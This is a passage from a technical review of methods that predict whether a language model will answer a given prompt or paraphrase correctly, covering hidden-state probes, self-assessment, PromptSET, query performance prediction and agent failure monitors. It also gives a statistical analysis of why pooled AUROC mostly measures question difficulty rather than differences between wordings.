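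Suppose two prompts differ by 0.02 in their general effect and the last term has a standard deviation of 0.05. A comparison on one question would rank them correctly 61% of the time. With 48 questions, the number Kwon and colleagues used for harmful answers, the ranking would be correct 97% of the time. They also averaged the behaviour itself over 50 responses to each of eight other questions, so random variation in individual responses had little effect on the correlation.

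A user with one query can't benefit in the same way from averaging over questions, which isolates a prompt's general effect and removes effects specific to a particular prompt and question together. Those specific effects may determine which paraphrase of the user's query fails. The user could reduce the role of chance by generating several answers to each wording, but would then no longer need the prediction.

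The prompts also differed widely in meaning. The 18 prompts for harmful answers included both "You give bad advice" and "You are a helpful, honest, and harmless assistant", and a signal could separate these two without being sensitive to wording. Of the 20 prompts about capitals, 12 asked for the style of an announcement or a public speech, one was the inoculation prompt, and seven were plain or discouraged capitals. If the first 13 all brought back capitals more often than the other seven, a measure that only separated the two groups would have an expected Spearman coefficient of about 0.68. The observed values of 0.90 and 0.92 suggest that hidden states also captured some differences within the groups.

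Kwon and colleagues chose the layer with the highest correlation for each model and behaviour, which tends to inflate the result. They say the prompts used for this choice were held out, which would reduce the problem, though their appendix lists only one set of prompts per behaviour. A fairly strong relation would probably remain under a stricter test, but it would still concern a specific trained behaviour and not the quality of an answer.

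### What the signals need in advance

Fu and Barez's distance requires an original wording known to work well. In the benchmark, the original was somewhat better than the average wording for Llama 2 13B, so distance from it could be a bad sign. A user doesn't know whether the wording they typed works well, and it may be the worst one. In that case, a paraphrase far from it would be more likely to help than to hurt.

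The other distance studies use reference points from training. Sun and colleagues knew which instructions the models had seen, and Kwon and colleagues had written the inoculation prompt. Companies often keep their training data private, and even a company that knows its own data would have to choose which of many training prompts to compare a new query with.

Using Heo and colleagues' direction requires no reference prompt, but finding it requires labelled successes and failures, which a user with a single query lacks. A company could collect the labels once, from many queries, and give every user the resulting probe. That would work only if the probe generalized to new kinds of request, and Heo and colleagues' probe did not generalize to new types of instruction.

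## Predicting which rewording of a question will fail: PromptSET (2025)

Measuring distances and directions in hidden states requires access to a model's internals, but other predictors use only the text of the prompt or ask the model whether it can answer. Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, compared several of these on PromptSET, a dataset of factual questions with nine rewordings each. The task is to predict whether a model will answer a given wording correctly. Trained predictors did better than chance, but the results don't show whether any of them could distinguish good wordings of the same question from bad ones.

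### The questions and their rewordings

Razavi and colleagues drew 11,469 questions from TriviaQA and HotpotQA, whose questions often require combining facts from several documents. Two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral NeMo, reworded the questions under instructions to keep the meaning. Both models then answered the originals and the rewordings, 114,690 prompts in all. A prompt counted as answerable by a model if the model's answer matched the one in the dataset. The researchers trained their predictors on 8,028 of the questions and tested them on the other 3,441.

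One of the paper's two examples of sensitive prompts asks which actor played Newman in the television comedy *Seinfeld* and also stars in *The Exes*. Llama correctly named Wayne Knight when the question opened with "What American actor and comedian", but replied "Jerry Seinfeld co-star" when it opened with "What is the name of the American actor".

The other example is less convincing. The original asks at which city the Blue and White Niles meet, and the rewording asks more vaguely at which "geographical location". According to the paper's text, Llama answered the originals correctly and failed on the rewordings, but the table lists "Sudan's confluence" for the original and "Khartoum", the correct answer, for the rewording. If the table has swapped them, "Sudan's confluence" was a reasonable reply to the vaguer question and was marked wrong only because the dataset's answer was a city.

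*VAP3*, an anonymous 2025 follow-up, prints more of the rewordings. One original question asks which member of the Monkees, a pop group, was born in Maryland but grew up in Washington DC. One rewording leaves out the birthplace and asks only for the Monkee "with a connection to the nation's capital". Razavi and colleagues filtered the rewordings for similarity to the original but mention no human review, whereas people checked every paraphrase in RobustAlpacaEval. Some of the failures in PromptSET therefore probably come from rewordings that changed the question.

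Razavi and colleagues also found that models were more likely to answer a rewording correctly if it closely resembled the original question. They suggest this is because the models had seen the original questions in training. Altered questions could also explain the finding, because a rewording further from the original is more likely to have lost part of its meaning.

### Three kinds of predictor

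For self-assessment, Razavi and colleagues asked each model whether it could answer the prompt. The idea goes back at least to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), which trained models to estimate the probability that they knew the answer to a question, written P(IK) for "I know". Razavi and colleagues used only prompting.

They also used the training prompts and their labels to train a text classifier based on BERT, a small language model that converts text into vectors.

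The remaining methods come from query performance prediction, a branch of search engine research that aims to estimate how good a query's results will be without anyone having to judge them. A search engine can use the estimate to decide, for example, whether to add words to a weak query. Some methods examine the retrieved documents, but a language model that answers directly retrieves none, so Razavi and colleagues could use only methods that examine the query.

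Many of those methods measure specificity, on the assumption that a precise query is easier to satisfy than a vague one. A classic measure is inverse document frequency, which in its basic form is

$$\mathrm{IDF}(w)=\log\frac{N}{n_w}$$

where $N$ is the number of documents in a collection and $n_w$ is the number that contain the word $w$. A word found in one document in ten scores 2.3, and a word found in one in 100,000 scores 11.5. PromptSET has no document collection, so the researchers used measures based on word vectors instead. These link each word in the prompt to words with similar vectors and calculate how central it is in the resulting network. To turn a score into a prediction, the researchers checked whether it was above or below the average.

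They also tested BERT-PE, a method originally developed to predict search performance. It feeds BERT's vector for the whole prompt into a small network that outputs a probability of success. For this task, it is effectively a second trained classifier.

### Accuracy and base rates

Razavi and colleagues report how well Llama predicts both Mistral's answers and Llama's own. On TriviaQA, its accuracy is 0.466 for Mistral's answers and 0.494 for its own, and only the second figure measures self-assessment.

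Judging these accuracies requires knowing how often the models answered correctly, because a predictor that always says "no" is right whenever the model fails. We can calculate this share from the published results. Let $b$ be the share of prompts answered correctly, $A$ the predictor's accuracy, $R$ its recall (the share of answerable prompts to which it says "yes") and $P$ its precision (the share of its "yes" verdicts that are right). The predictor's errors are the answerable prompts it misses and its false "yes" verdicts, so

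$$1-A=b(1-R)+bR\left(\frac{1}{P}-1\right),\qquad b=\frac{1-A}{1-2R+R/P}$$

For Llama's self-assessment on HotpotQA, $A$ is 0.1674, $R$ is 0.9408 and $P$ is 0.1127, which gives $b$ = 0.11. Nearly all the other HotpotQA results give the same $b$. On TriviaQA, Llama answered about 48% of prompts correctly and Mistral about 45%.

The table shows how well several methods predicted Llama's answers. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a method predicts correctly. A method that always makes the same prediction scores 0.5. For yes-or-no predictions, balanced accuracy equals the AUROC if ties count as half. The balanced accuracies and the top row were calculated from the published figures.

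| Predictor | TriviaQA: accuracy | TriviaQA: balanced | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict failure | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| Llama's self-assessment | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.51 |
| Mistral's forecast for Llama | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Specificity (inverse edge frequency) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| BERT classifier | 0.66 | 0.66 | – | – |
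| BERT-PE | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

When asked whether it could answer each TriviaQA prompt, Llama output "yes" for 97% of them. The rate was 98% for prompts it answered correctly and 96% for those it got wrong, so its output barely distinguished the two. Mistral output "yes" for 74% of the prompts, but its balanced accuracy was only 0.53, where chance is 0.5, and was the same whether it was predicting the correctness of its own answers or Llama's.

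On HotpotQA, BERT-PE's accuracy is 0.71, well below the 0.89 that a predictor would get by always predicting failure. BERT-PE still has some use there, since Llama correctly answered 21% of the prompts it marked as answerable, compared with 11% of all prompts. BERT-PE's balanced accuracy is also the same on both datasets.

The table omits the BERT classifier's HotpotQA results because they contradict the rest. The paper reports a recall of 0.034 and an accuracy of 0.532. If the model answers only 11% of prompts correctly, a classifier that misses nearly every answerable prompt and has few false alarms would have an accuracy of about 0.89.

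### Hard questions or bad wordings?

Razavi and colleagues calculate accuracy over all prompts for all questions, so a predictor can do well just by recognizing hard questions. PromptSET's labels differ a lot between questions. A model that answered the original correctly usually answered many of the rewordings correctly too, while a model that failed on the original most often got only one rewording right. The 0.66 in the table may come entirely from a classifier learning which topics and types of question the model tends to get wrong.

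The researchers did not report how well the predictors separate successful from failed wordings of the same question, although the dataset's ten labels per question would have allowed this test. They did find rewordings that one or both models answered correctly after both had failed on the original wording, and they see this as evidence that rewording can turn a wrong answer into a right one. Rewording may help, but repeating the original wording could produce the same result. If a model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly whatever the wording, it has a 96% chance of answering at least one of nine rewordings correctly. The paper describes only one answer per prompt, so the labels can't rule out this explanation.

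### Training on the rewordings

*VAP3* tries to improve on BERT-PE by using a prompt's rewordings as input. It pairs the prompt $p$ with each of its rewordings $v$, feeds each pair to BERT and a small network, and averages the resulting probabilities:

$$\mu(p)=\mathbb{E}_{v}\big[f(p,v)\big]$$

During training, the method also shifts the input vectors slightly in the direction that most increases the prediction error, but leaves the labels unchanged. This is meant to keep trivial changes, such as typos, from affecting the predictions.

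*VAP3* reports an accuracy of 0.693 on TriviaQA and 0.730 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.648 and 0.710 for BERT-PE. However, the BERT-PE figures are identical to those in PromptSET's Mistral block, although *VAP3* says it uses Llama's data. The formula above also gives different shares of correct answers for the two methods (on HotpotQA, 23% for *VAP3* and 11% for BERT-PE), so they were probably not tested on the same labels. With 23% answered correctly, always predicting failure would have an accuracy of 0.77, which is again higher than the trained predictor's.

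The TriviaQA result is harder to interpret because it implies that the model answered 67% of the prompts correctly, but the paper's results for random guessing imply 51%. If 67% is right, always predicting success would be almost as accurate as *VAP3*.

Even a real gain might not help with choosing a wording. Averaging over a question's rewordings should give a good estimate of the question's difficulty, but it also tends to make the predictions for different wordings more alike. Training the network to ignore small changes could have the same effect, and the two Newman questions differ by only a small change.

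### Choosing among search queries

Search engine researchers have compared wordings of a single request more directly. In *Can QPP Choose the Right Query Variant?*, Arabzadeh, Drozdov and colleagues (2026) tested choosing among queries on one topic, which they distinguish from predicting which topics are hard. They had GPT-4o write 30 variants of each of 56 requests. For every variant, a search engine retrieved passages and a language model wrote an answer from the top five. The score reflects how many of the facts identified by human assessors appeared in the answer.

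Across the variants, the correlation between specificity scores and answer quality was at most 0.24 with keyword search and 0.16 with vector search. Choosing the variant with the highest specificity score still improved answers. With keyword search, choosing by the best specificity measure raised the average answer score from 0.273 for the original query to 0.398. Always choosing the best variant would have raised it to 0.511.

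Much of that gain may come from added content rather than from choosing well among equivalent wordings. Several methods for generating variants add text, such as a made-up passage that answers the question, which gives the search engine more words to match. A predictor could raise the score by picking these variants over the short original, even if it couldn't rank two paraphrases with the same content.

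In the study, predictors that examine the retrieved documents were better at identifying variants that retrieved relevant passages, but these variants often did not lead to the best answers. With keyword search, choosing the variant with the best-ranked passages gave answers that scored 0.344 on a stricter measure, compared with 0.377 when choosing by specificity.

### Can newer models forecast their own success?

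Overconfidence persists in models newer than Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral NeMo, which date from 2024. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks before attempting it. All the models overestimated their success rate, though most ranked the tasks better than chance. Larger and newer models were generally no better at ranking them, except in the Claude family. In a second experiment, the models received a series of tasks chosen so that they could solve half. After eight tasks, every model still predicted a success rate above 50%, although some had become less overconfident.

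In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked models to forecast how likely they were to succeed at tasks carried out by typing commands into a computer. GLM-5.2, a strong open-weight model, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on one benchmark and 15 on a harder one. The much smaller Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its success rate by 38 and 41 points. On one task, both models gave themselves an 88% chance, but GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen in none.

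How overconfident a model appears depends on how hard the questions are. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that 11 models averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy, with overconfidence on hard tests and underconfidence on easy ones. Those models gave their confidence along with their answers rather than beforehand, but the PromptSET results show a similar pattern. Llama's success rate fell from 48% on TriviaQA to 11% on HotpotQA, while the share of prompts it predicted it could answer fell only from 97% to 93%.

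An overconfident model could still choose a good wording, because the choice depends only on how it ranks the wordings. PromptSET's yes-or-no verdicts can't show how a model would rank two wordings if it says it can answer both.

Training can improve a model's judgment of whether it can solve a problem. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) had models choose between solving a problem themselves and passing it to a stronger model. Before training, two small Qwen3 models chose to solve essentially all of 722 programming problems, although they succeeded on only 56% and 68% of attempts. The researchers then trained the models by reinforcement learning on mathematics or science questions, rewarding each model when its choice matched its earlier results on the question. For both models, the quality of choices on mathematics rose from just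 over 0.5 to 0.80, where 1 is perfect, with almost no loss of problem-solving ability.

The trained models had learned something about their own abilities, since their choices on the programming problems tracked their own success rates more closely than they tracked an unrelated model's. Yang and colleagues also tested whether the models were merely recognizing which benchmark a mathematics question came from, by shuffling the choices among the questions within each benchmark. The scores fell by 3 to 10 points, so the models could tell some hard questions from easy ones within a benchmark. But the shuffled scores were still well above 0.5, which suggests that much of the models' apparent skill came from recognizing the benchmark.

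None of these studies tested predictions on different wordings of the same task. The shuffling test would work on PromptSET, with a predictor's predictions shuffled among the ten wordings of each question. Shuffling would lower the predictor's score only if it detects bad wordings as well as hard questions.

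## Activation probes that predict correctness before an answer is written

When Llama 3.1 8B stated whether it could answer PromptSET's questions, it did barely better than chance. Probes on a model's hidden states predict its success much better. In *No Answer Needed* (2025), Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues trained linear probes on trivia questions for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The probes also worked on other sets of factual questions, and they predicted correct answers better than the models' stated confidence did. In 2026, several studies reported AUROCs of 0.8 to 0.9 for such probes. However, these scores compare different questions, so they don't show whether a probe can distinguish a good wording of a question from a bad one.

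### Training and testing a probe

*LLMs Encode Their Failures* describes a typical procedure. The researchers had each model answer thousands of mathematics questions and several hundred programming tasks. They labelled each question by the result of a single attempt, by a majority vote over five attempts, or by whether any of five attempts succeeded, depending on the test. They also ran each question through the model without generating an answer, and recorded the hidden states at the end of the prompt. Chat software ends every prompt with a fixed marker that opens the model's turn, so the last token is always the same. Its hidden state differs between questions because it depends on all the text before it.

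The probe turns a hidden state $h(x)$ into a probability of success:

$$\hat p(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-w\cdot h(x)}}$$

Training looks for the weights $w$ that minimize

$$-\sum_i\big[y_i\log\hat p(x_i)+(1-y_i)\log(1-\hat p(x_i))\big]+\alpha\lVert w\rVert^2$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if the model succeeded on question $i$ and 0 if it failed. The sum is small when the probe gives high probabilities to successes and low ones to failures. The last term penalizes large weights, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly.

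The penalty matters because even a linear probe can memorize the labels when each hidden state contains more numbers than there are training tasks. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* used 2,560 numbers per task and had about 355 tasks to train on.

Researchers also have to choose a layer and a penalty strength. If they pick the combination that does best on the test tasks, the reported score will be too high. The code study avoided this by making the choice within the training data:

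1. Set aside a random fifth of the 444 tasks for testing.
2. Divide the other tasks into five parts. For each layer and penalty strength, train on four parts and check the result on the fifth, rotating through all five.
3. Retrain the best combination on all the training tasks, and score it once on the test tasks.
4. Repeat with 50 different random splits and average the scores.

The average AUROC was 0.881. The paper gives a margin of error of 0.008, but that covers only variation between the random splits. All 50 splits reuse the same tasks, and the uncertainty from having only 444 of them is probably nearer 0.03.

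### What hidden states add to the text

A probe may score well because the hidden state contains information that anyone could get from the question. For example, questions that are long or mention certain topics may be harder. Researchers test for this by training simple predictors on the text alone.

*LLMs Encode Their Failures* used two such baselines. One is based only on the number of words, and the other on which words occur, with more weight on words that are rare in the dataset. The table gives each method's AUROC for selected models. The mathematics scores are averages over three benchmarks, and the programming scores are for LiveCodeBench, which the code study also used.

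| Model and success criterion | Success rate | Linear probe | Words | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, mathematics, one attempt | 72.4% | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, mathematics, one attempt | 80.9% | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, mathematics, one attempt | 52.5% | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning, mathematics, vote of five | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
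| GPT-OSS-20B, high reasoning, mathematics, vote of five | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, programming, any of five | 14% | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, programming, any of five | 15% | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B, programming, any of five | 30% | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.59 |

The probe usually beat both baselines on mathematics, scoring as much as 0.20 higher than the baseline that used only the words. On programming, that baseline did almost as well as the probe, and slightly better for the DeepSeek model.

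The code study compared its probe only with prompt length, which is a weak baseline on LiveCodeBench. Length alone had an AUROC of 0.657, and the probe still had 0.842 after the researchers removed the linear effect of length from the hidden states. But if words predict success for the code study's model as well as they do for the three models in the table's programming rows, most of the gap between length's 0.657 and the probe's 0.881 may reflect vocabulary.

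For GPT-OSS-20B, more reasoning raised the success rate but lowered the probe's AUROC from 0.78 to 0.64. Part of that drop could be noise, because one of the three mathematics benchmarks has only 30 questions and the model failed just two of them at high reasoning, so a third of the average depends on those two failures. But a larger test on 2,975 competition questions showed the same trend, with the Spearman correlation between the probe's predictions and the model's success rate falling from 0.58 at low reasoning to 0.40 at high reasoning.

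On those competition questions, the researchers also trained probes to predict how hard each question is for secondary-school students. Across all the models tested, these predictions had a correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 with the actual difficulty, compared with 0.40 to 0.64 for predictions of the model's own success rate. The hidden states were therefore more useful for predicting difficulty for students, which rewording the question would probably change little.

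*IntroLM* (Hosseini Kasnavieh, Haffari and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B to estimate its own probability of success while it reads the prompt. A special token is appended to the prompt, and a small classifier turns the hidden state at that token into the probability. A layer with weights $W$ computes $hW$ from an ordinary token's hidden state $h$, but $h(W+\Delta W)$ from the special token's. Training changes only $\Delta W$, the special token and the classifier. The model ignores the special token when it writes its answer, so the answer doesn't change.

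The table compares the AUROC of this method with those of a plain classifier on the last token of the prompt and DeBERTa, a separate text model trained on the same labels. The general questions come from MMLU, MMLU-Pro and GSM8K.

| Prompts | Special token | Plain classifier | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 0.891 | 0.871 | 0.758 |
| HotpotQA with source texts | 0.863 | 0.810 | 0.718 |
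| Chat requests | 0.901 | – | 0.863 |

Most of the advantage over DeBERTa comes from using Qwen's own hidden states, since the plain classifier already has most of that advantage. On HotpotQA the comparison may be unfair to DeBERTa, because the prompts average about 1,500 tokens and classifiers of its type usually read no more than 512. This limit can't explain the gap on the general questions, which average about 300 tokens. On chat requests, where another model graded the answers, DeBERTa came within 0.04 of the special token without access to Qwen's internals.

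Kazei (2026) used stricter baselines in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*. The study's 784 factual questions cover well-known facts, obscure facts and events after the models' training data ends. An older model will probably get a question that mentions 2025 wrong, so a probe could score well just by detecting the year. Kazei therefore trained four baselines. The first used the question's words, the second used features such as its length and any year it mentions, the third used those features plus its subject area, and the fourth used all of these plus its category of expected difficulty. Kazei reports the probe's accuracy minus that of the best baseline.

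For Qwen3-1.7B, the probe predicted correctness 2.4 percentage points more accurately than the best baseline overall. It was 3.0 points more accurate on questions about events before the cutoff, but 2.5 points less accurate on obscure facts. Accuracy varied by 3 to 6 points between test folds, so none of these differences is clearly distinct from zero, although repeated resampling supported the overall one.

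The probe's margin over the best baseline can be much larger than 3 points. On two other sets of factual questions, PopQA and TriviaQA, the probe for Llama 3.2 3B beat the best baseline by about 25 and 21 points. The margin for Qwen3-1.7B on PopQA was 4.4 points, and a larger Qwen model did little better, so size doesn't explain the difference. Kazei points to a stage of Llama's training that taught the model to refuse questions it tended to answer confidently and wrongly. Models trained this way may have hidden states that better predict whether their answers will be correct.

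On Kazei's own questions, refusals were easier to predict than errors. The probe separated upcoming refusals from wrong answers 7.4 points better than the best baseline on Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 points better on Gemma 2 2B. Qwen's refusals nearly always open with the same phrase about its knowledge cutoff, and the hidden state at the end of the prompt determines the first token of the answer. Whether an answer is correct also depends on facts outside the model. A probe might therefore detect a wording that triggers a refusal more easily than one that leads to a wrong fact, though Kazei did not test different wordings.

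### Splitting AUROC into two parts

All these probes did better than Cao and colleagues' paraphrase probe, which stayed near chance. A shortage of training data can't fully explain the gap, because the code probe trained on about 355 prompts and theirs on about 825, though these were wordings of only 75 queries. A more important difference is that Cao and colleagues compared wordings of the same query, while the other studies compared different questions.

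We can see how much this matters by splitting the AUROC. Suppose a dataset has several units, such as tasks that a model attempts repeatedly or queries with several wordings. Unit $u$ has $P_u$ failures and $N_u$ successes, and the totals are $P$ and $N$. There are $PN$ ways to pair a failure with a success. Give each pair a score $c$ of 1 if the predictor assigns the failure a higher risk, ½ if the risks are equal and 0 otherwise. The AUROC over the whole dataset, called the pooled AUROC, is the average of these scores. Grouping the pairs by whether both members belong to the same unit gives

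$$A_{\text{pool}}=\frac{1}{PN}\Big(\sum_{\text{same unit}}c+\sum_{\text{different units}}c\Big)=w\,A_{\text{within}}+(1-w)\,A_{\text{cross}}$$

$$w=\frac{\sum_u P_uN_u}{PN}$$

Here $A_{\text{within}}$ is the average score over same-unit pairs, $A_{\text{cross}}$ is the average over pairs from different units, and $w$ is the share of pairs from the same unit.

Bulut (2026) draws two conclusions from this formula in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*. If a predictor gives everything in a unit the same risk, every same-unit pair is a tie, so $A_{\text{within}}$ is exactly 0.5. If a dataset has only one attempt per question, it has no same-unit pairs, so $w$ is zero. The correctness probes described above were all tested with one prompt and one label per question, so their AUROCs don't measure how well they would compare different wordings of the same question.

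*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with two programming tasks. An agent, a model that works through a task in many steps using software tools, attempted each task ten times. It solved one nine times and the other once. A predictor could ignore what happens in a run and give every run its task's failure rate, 0.1 for the easy task and 0.9 for the hard one.

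The 20 runs contain ten failures and ten successes, which make 100 pairs:

- 81 pairs match a failure on the hard task with a success on the easy one, and the predictor ranks them correctly.
- One pair matches the failure on the easy task with the success on the hard one, and the predictor ranks it wrongly.
- 18 pairs come from the same task, nine from each, and all are ties.

The pooled AUROC is high, at $(81+\tfrac12\cdot18)/100=0.90$, but within each task it is exactly 0.50, so the predictor is no better than chance at identifying which run of a task will fail.

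In this example, 18% of the pairs come from the same task. The share shrinks as the number of tasks grows. If there are $n$ units with equally many attempts, and unit $u$ has a failure rate of $p_u$, the formula for $w$ becomes

$$w=\frac1n\cdot\frac{\operatorname{mean}\big[p_u(1-p_u)\big]}{\bar p(1-\bar p)}$$

where $\bar p$ is the overall failure rate. The second fraction is the share of the variance in outcomes that lies within units, the same quantity that Romanou and colleagues estimated for wordings. For the two tasks it is 0.09 divided by 0.25, or 36%, and halving it gives the 18%.

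A small $w$ therefore doesn't mean that differences within units are small. One of the agent study's datasets has 500 tasks with ten attempts each, and only 0.068% of its failure-success pairs come from the same task. Multiplying that share by 500 shows that about a third of the variance in outcomes was still between runs of the same task. The pooled AUROC barely tests a predictor's ability to explain that variance.

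### Predicting which run of a task will fail

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues applied this analysis to several large collections of agent runs. In the two collections where they report the share for a single model, more than 99.93% of the pairs compared runs of different tasks.

That alone doesn't prove that published predictors only detect difficulty, because a monitor that detected every failing run would also rank runs from different tasks correctly. Finding out what a predictor detects requires measuring its AUROC within tasks.

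The table shows the results for 80,036 attempts at programming tasks by agents based on three Llama 3 models. The difficulty oracle scores each run by the failure rate of its task and model, and the other predictors use the agent's behaviour up to a given turn. The within-task column compares only runs of the same task by the same model.

| Predictor | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
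| Difficulty oracle | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| Behaviour in the first 2 turns | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| Behaviour in the first 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| Behaviour in the first 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| Behaviour in the first 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |

The oracle has by far the highest pooled score, although it uses nothing from the current run. It isn't practical, because it requires other runs of the same task. Task features known in advance can also predict well. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite an earlier predictor that scored 0.841 on new programming tasks before the agent had started.

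Monitors designed by other researchers did no better early on. The agent study rebuilt one with some of the highest reported pooled scores. After one turn, its AUROC was 0.565 pooled and 0.507 within tasks. Another monitor reached 0.72 pooled before the agent had done anything, when its within-task AUROC was necessarily 0.500. After the agent's first step, this second monitor's within-task AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.52. Overall, early monitors scored between 0.50 and 0.55 within tasks.

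Probes on hidden states also did little better than chance within tasks. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained them on two open-weight models after one, three, five and ten turns, and the average within-task AUROCs were 0.513 and 0.509. A probe given a feature that encoded the outcome scored 1.000, so the method could detect a signal when one was present. For the first model, a baseline that used only the length of the run so far beat the best probe by 0.03 to 0.09 on the pooled measure, but scored 0.502 to 0.503 within tasks. The data rule out a within-task AUROC above about 0.55 for that model, but not a weaker signal.

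The signal grew stronger as runs went on. Among runs that lasted at least ten turns, within-task AUROC rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. The signal also tended to be weaker for stronger agents. Across 17 models in another dataset, the correlation between capability and within-task AUROC was −0.66. The weakest model's failures were quite predictable, with an AUROC of 0.832, while the AUROCs for the two strongest models were 0.444 and 0.490.

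Bulut found a similar gap in mathematical reasoning, using a rebuilt version of a published probe that predicts success from a model's hidden states after it has written only four tokens. The probe's pooled AUROC was 0.849 on 128 problems, but it fell to 0.496 when Bulut tested the probe within the 22 problems that had enough successes and failures among their 256 attempts.

A probe trained on pooled data might miss a within-problem signal because differences between problems are much larger. Bulut checked this by subtracting each problem's average hidden state before training, which removes anything that all attempts at the problem share. The new probe scored 0.490 after four tokens and 0.556 after 32. Most of the signal came from three problems on which failures were rare. On two of these, the failed attempts were much shorter than the successful ones, apparently because the model had answered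 without reasoning.

A signal that detects only difficulty can still save money. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* used its probes to send each mathematics question to one of several models, weighing the predicted chance of success against cost. On one benchmark, this matched the accuracy of the best model at about 70% lower cost. In the agent study, a policy that favoured tasks with a good chance of success solved 162 tasks within a limit of two million tokens, compared with 53 for a policy that took them in turn. Using a monitor to stop runs that seemed likely to fail did not help. In simulations on one dataset, a monitor needed a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 to 0.93 before stopping runs was worthwhile.

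### From repeated runs to paraphrases

The same arithmetic applies to paraphrases. RobustAlpacaEval has 100 queries with 11 wordings each, or 1,100 prompts. Only 5,500 of the 604,450 possible pairs of prompts (0.9%) compare two wordings of the same query.

The share of pairs that come from the same query is even smaller when outcomes are right or wrong. If wording accounts for half of the variance, as in Romanou and colleagues' upper estimate for most open-weight models, only 0.5% of the failure-success pairs among 100 queries come from the same query. If a predictor went from guessing on these pairs to ranking all of them correctly, with no change on the others, its pooled AUROC would rise by only 0.0025. In PromptSET's test set, which has 3,441 questions, the share can't exceed 0.03%.

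Every repeated run of a task starts from the same prompt, so a probe that uses only the prompt gives every run the same risk, and its within-task AUROC is 0.5 by construction. Paraphrases have different text and therefore different hidden states, as the distances Fu and Barez measured confirm. A probe can give them different risks, which may be informative, so the near-chance results for agents don't imply that a probe must fail on paraphrases.

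Part of the variation among paraphrases is also predictable in principle. When the same prompt succeeds on one run and fails on the next, the cause is chance or something that happens during the run. When two wordings lead to different results, the cause may be the wording. But if each wording has been run only once, chance still limits how well a predictor can score. Suppose one wording succeeds 60% of the time and another 40%. If each is run once, the better wording alone succeeds 36% of the time, and the worse one alone succeeds 16% of the time. Even a predictor that always ranked the better wording higher would be right for only 36 of every 52 pairs with different results, for an AUROC of 0.69.

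Cao and colleagues' probe appears to be the only published one scored on pairs of wordings of the same query. Heo and colleagues' instruction-following direction reportedly responds to phrasing, but their AUROC did not separately measure how well it distinguishes between wordings of one request.

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested the effect of rewording answers, not questions. The researchers took a correct and an incorrect answer to each of 817 questions and put each answer into five forms, for example by adding "To be precise" or "Simply put" in front. The form of the answer accounted for only 5.4% of the variance in the part of the hidden states that separated correct from incorrect answers. Ignoring such phrases is useful in a probe that checks answers, but a probe that ignored the wording of questions to the same extent would have little basis for choosing among paraphrases.

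Kirin compared correct and incorrect answers to the same question, using hidden states from the first 48 tokens of each answer. The probe gave the correct answer the higher score in 74% of 73 pairs from questions it had not trained on, but a simple classifier that used only the words in those tokens reached 75%. Much of the signal came from timing, because the result usually appeared earlier in incorrect answers. A probe tested on paraphrases also has to beat a baseline that uses the text. Otherwise it may be detecting only that one paraphrase is longer or vaguer than another.

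PromptSET is large enough for such a test. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues give a formula for how far the within-unit AUROC of a predictor with no skill will stray from 0.5 by chance:

$$\sigma=\frac{\sqrt{\sum_u P_uN_u(P_u+N_u+1)/12}}{\sum_u P_uN_u}$$

If only a third of PromptSET's 3,441 test questions had mixed results, and each of those had just one wording whose result differed from the other nine, there would still be 10,323 pairs, and $\sigma$ would be 0.009. By the study's standard of 2.8 times $\sigma$, the test would probably detect a within-query AUROC as low as 0.53. Cao and colleagues' test, on about 25 queries, was too small to detect such a weak signal reliably.

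## Trained evaluators that read the prompt instead of running it

Unlike a probe, a trained evaluator can predict how well a model will perform on a prompt without access to the model's internals, if someone has collected that model's results on other prompts. The text classifiers for PromptSET are one example. Other evaluators score a question together with an instruction, or an instruction alone. Some have ranked prompts much better than Cao and colleagues' probe did, but those prompts usually gave the model different instructions, not just different wordings of the same instruction.

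### Prompt-OIRL

Sun, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2023), in *Query-Dependent Prompt Evaluation and Optimization with Offline Inverse RL*, built an early evaluator, Prompt-OIRL. It learns from the records researchers produce when they benchmark several instructions on the same questions, which show which instruction worked on which question. Its training data covered arithmetic questions and six instructions, ranging from "The answer is:" to a request to imagine three experts working through the problem. Prompt-OIRL converts the question and the instruction into vectors, and XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, uses them to predict whether the language model's answer will be right.

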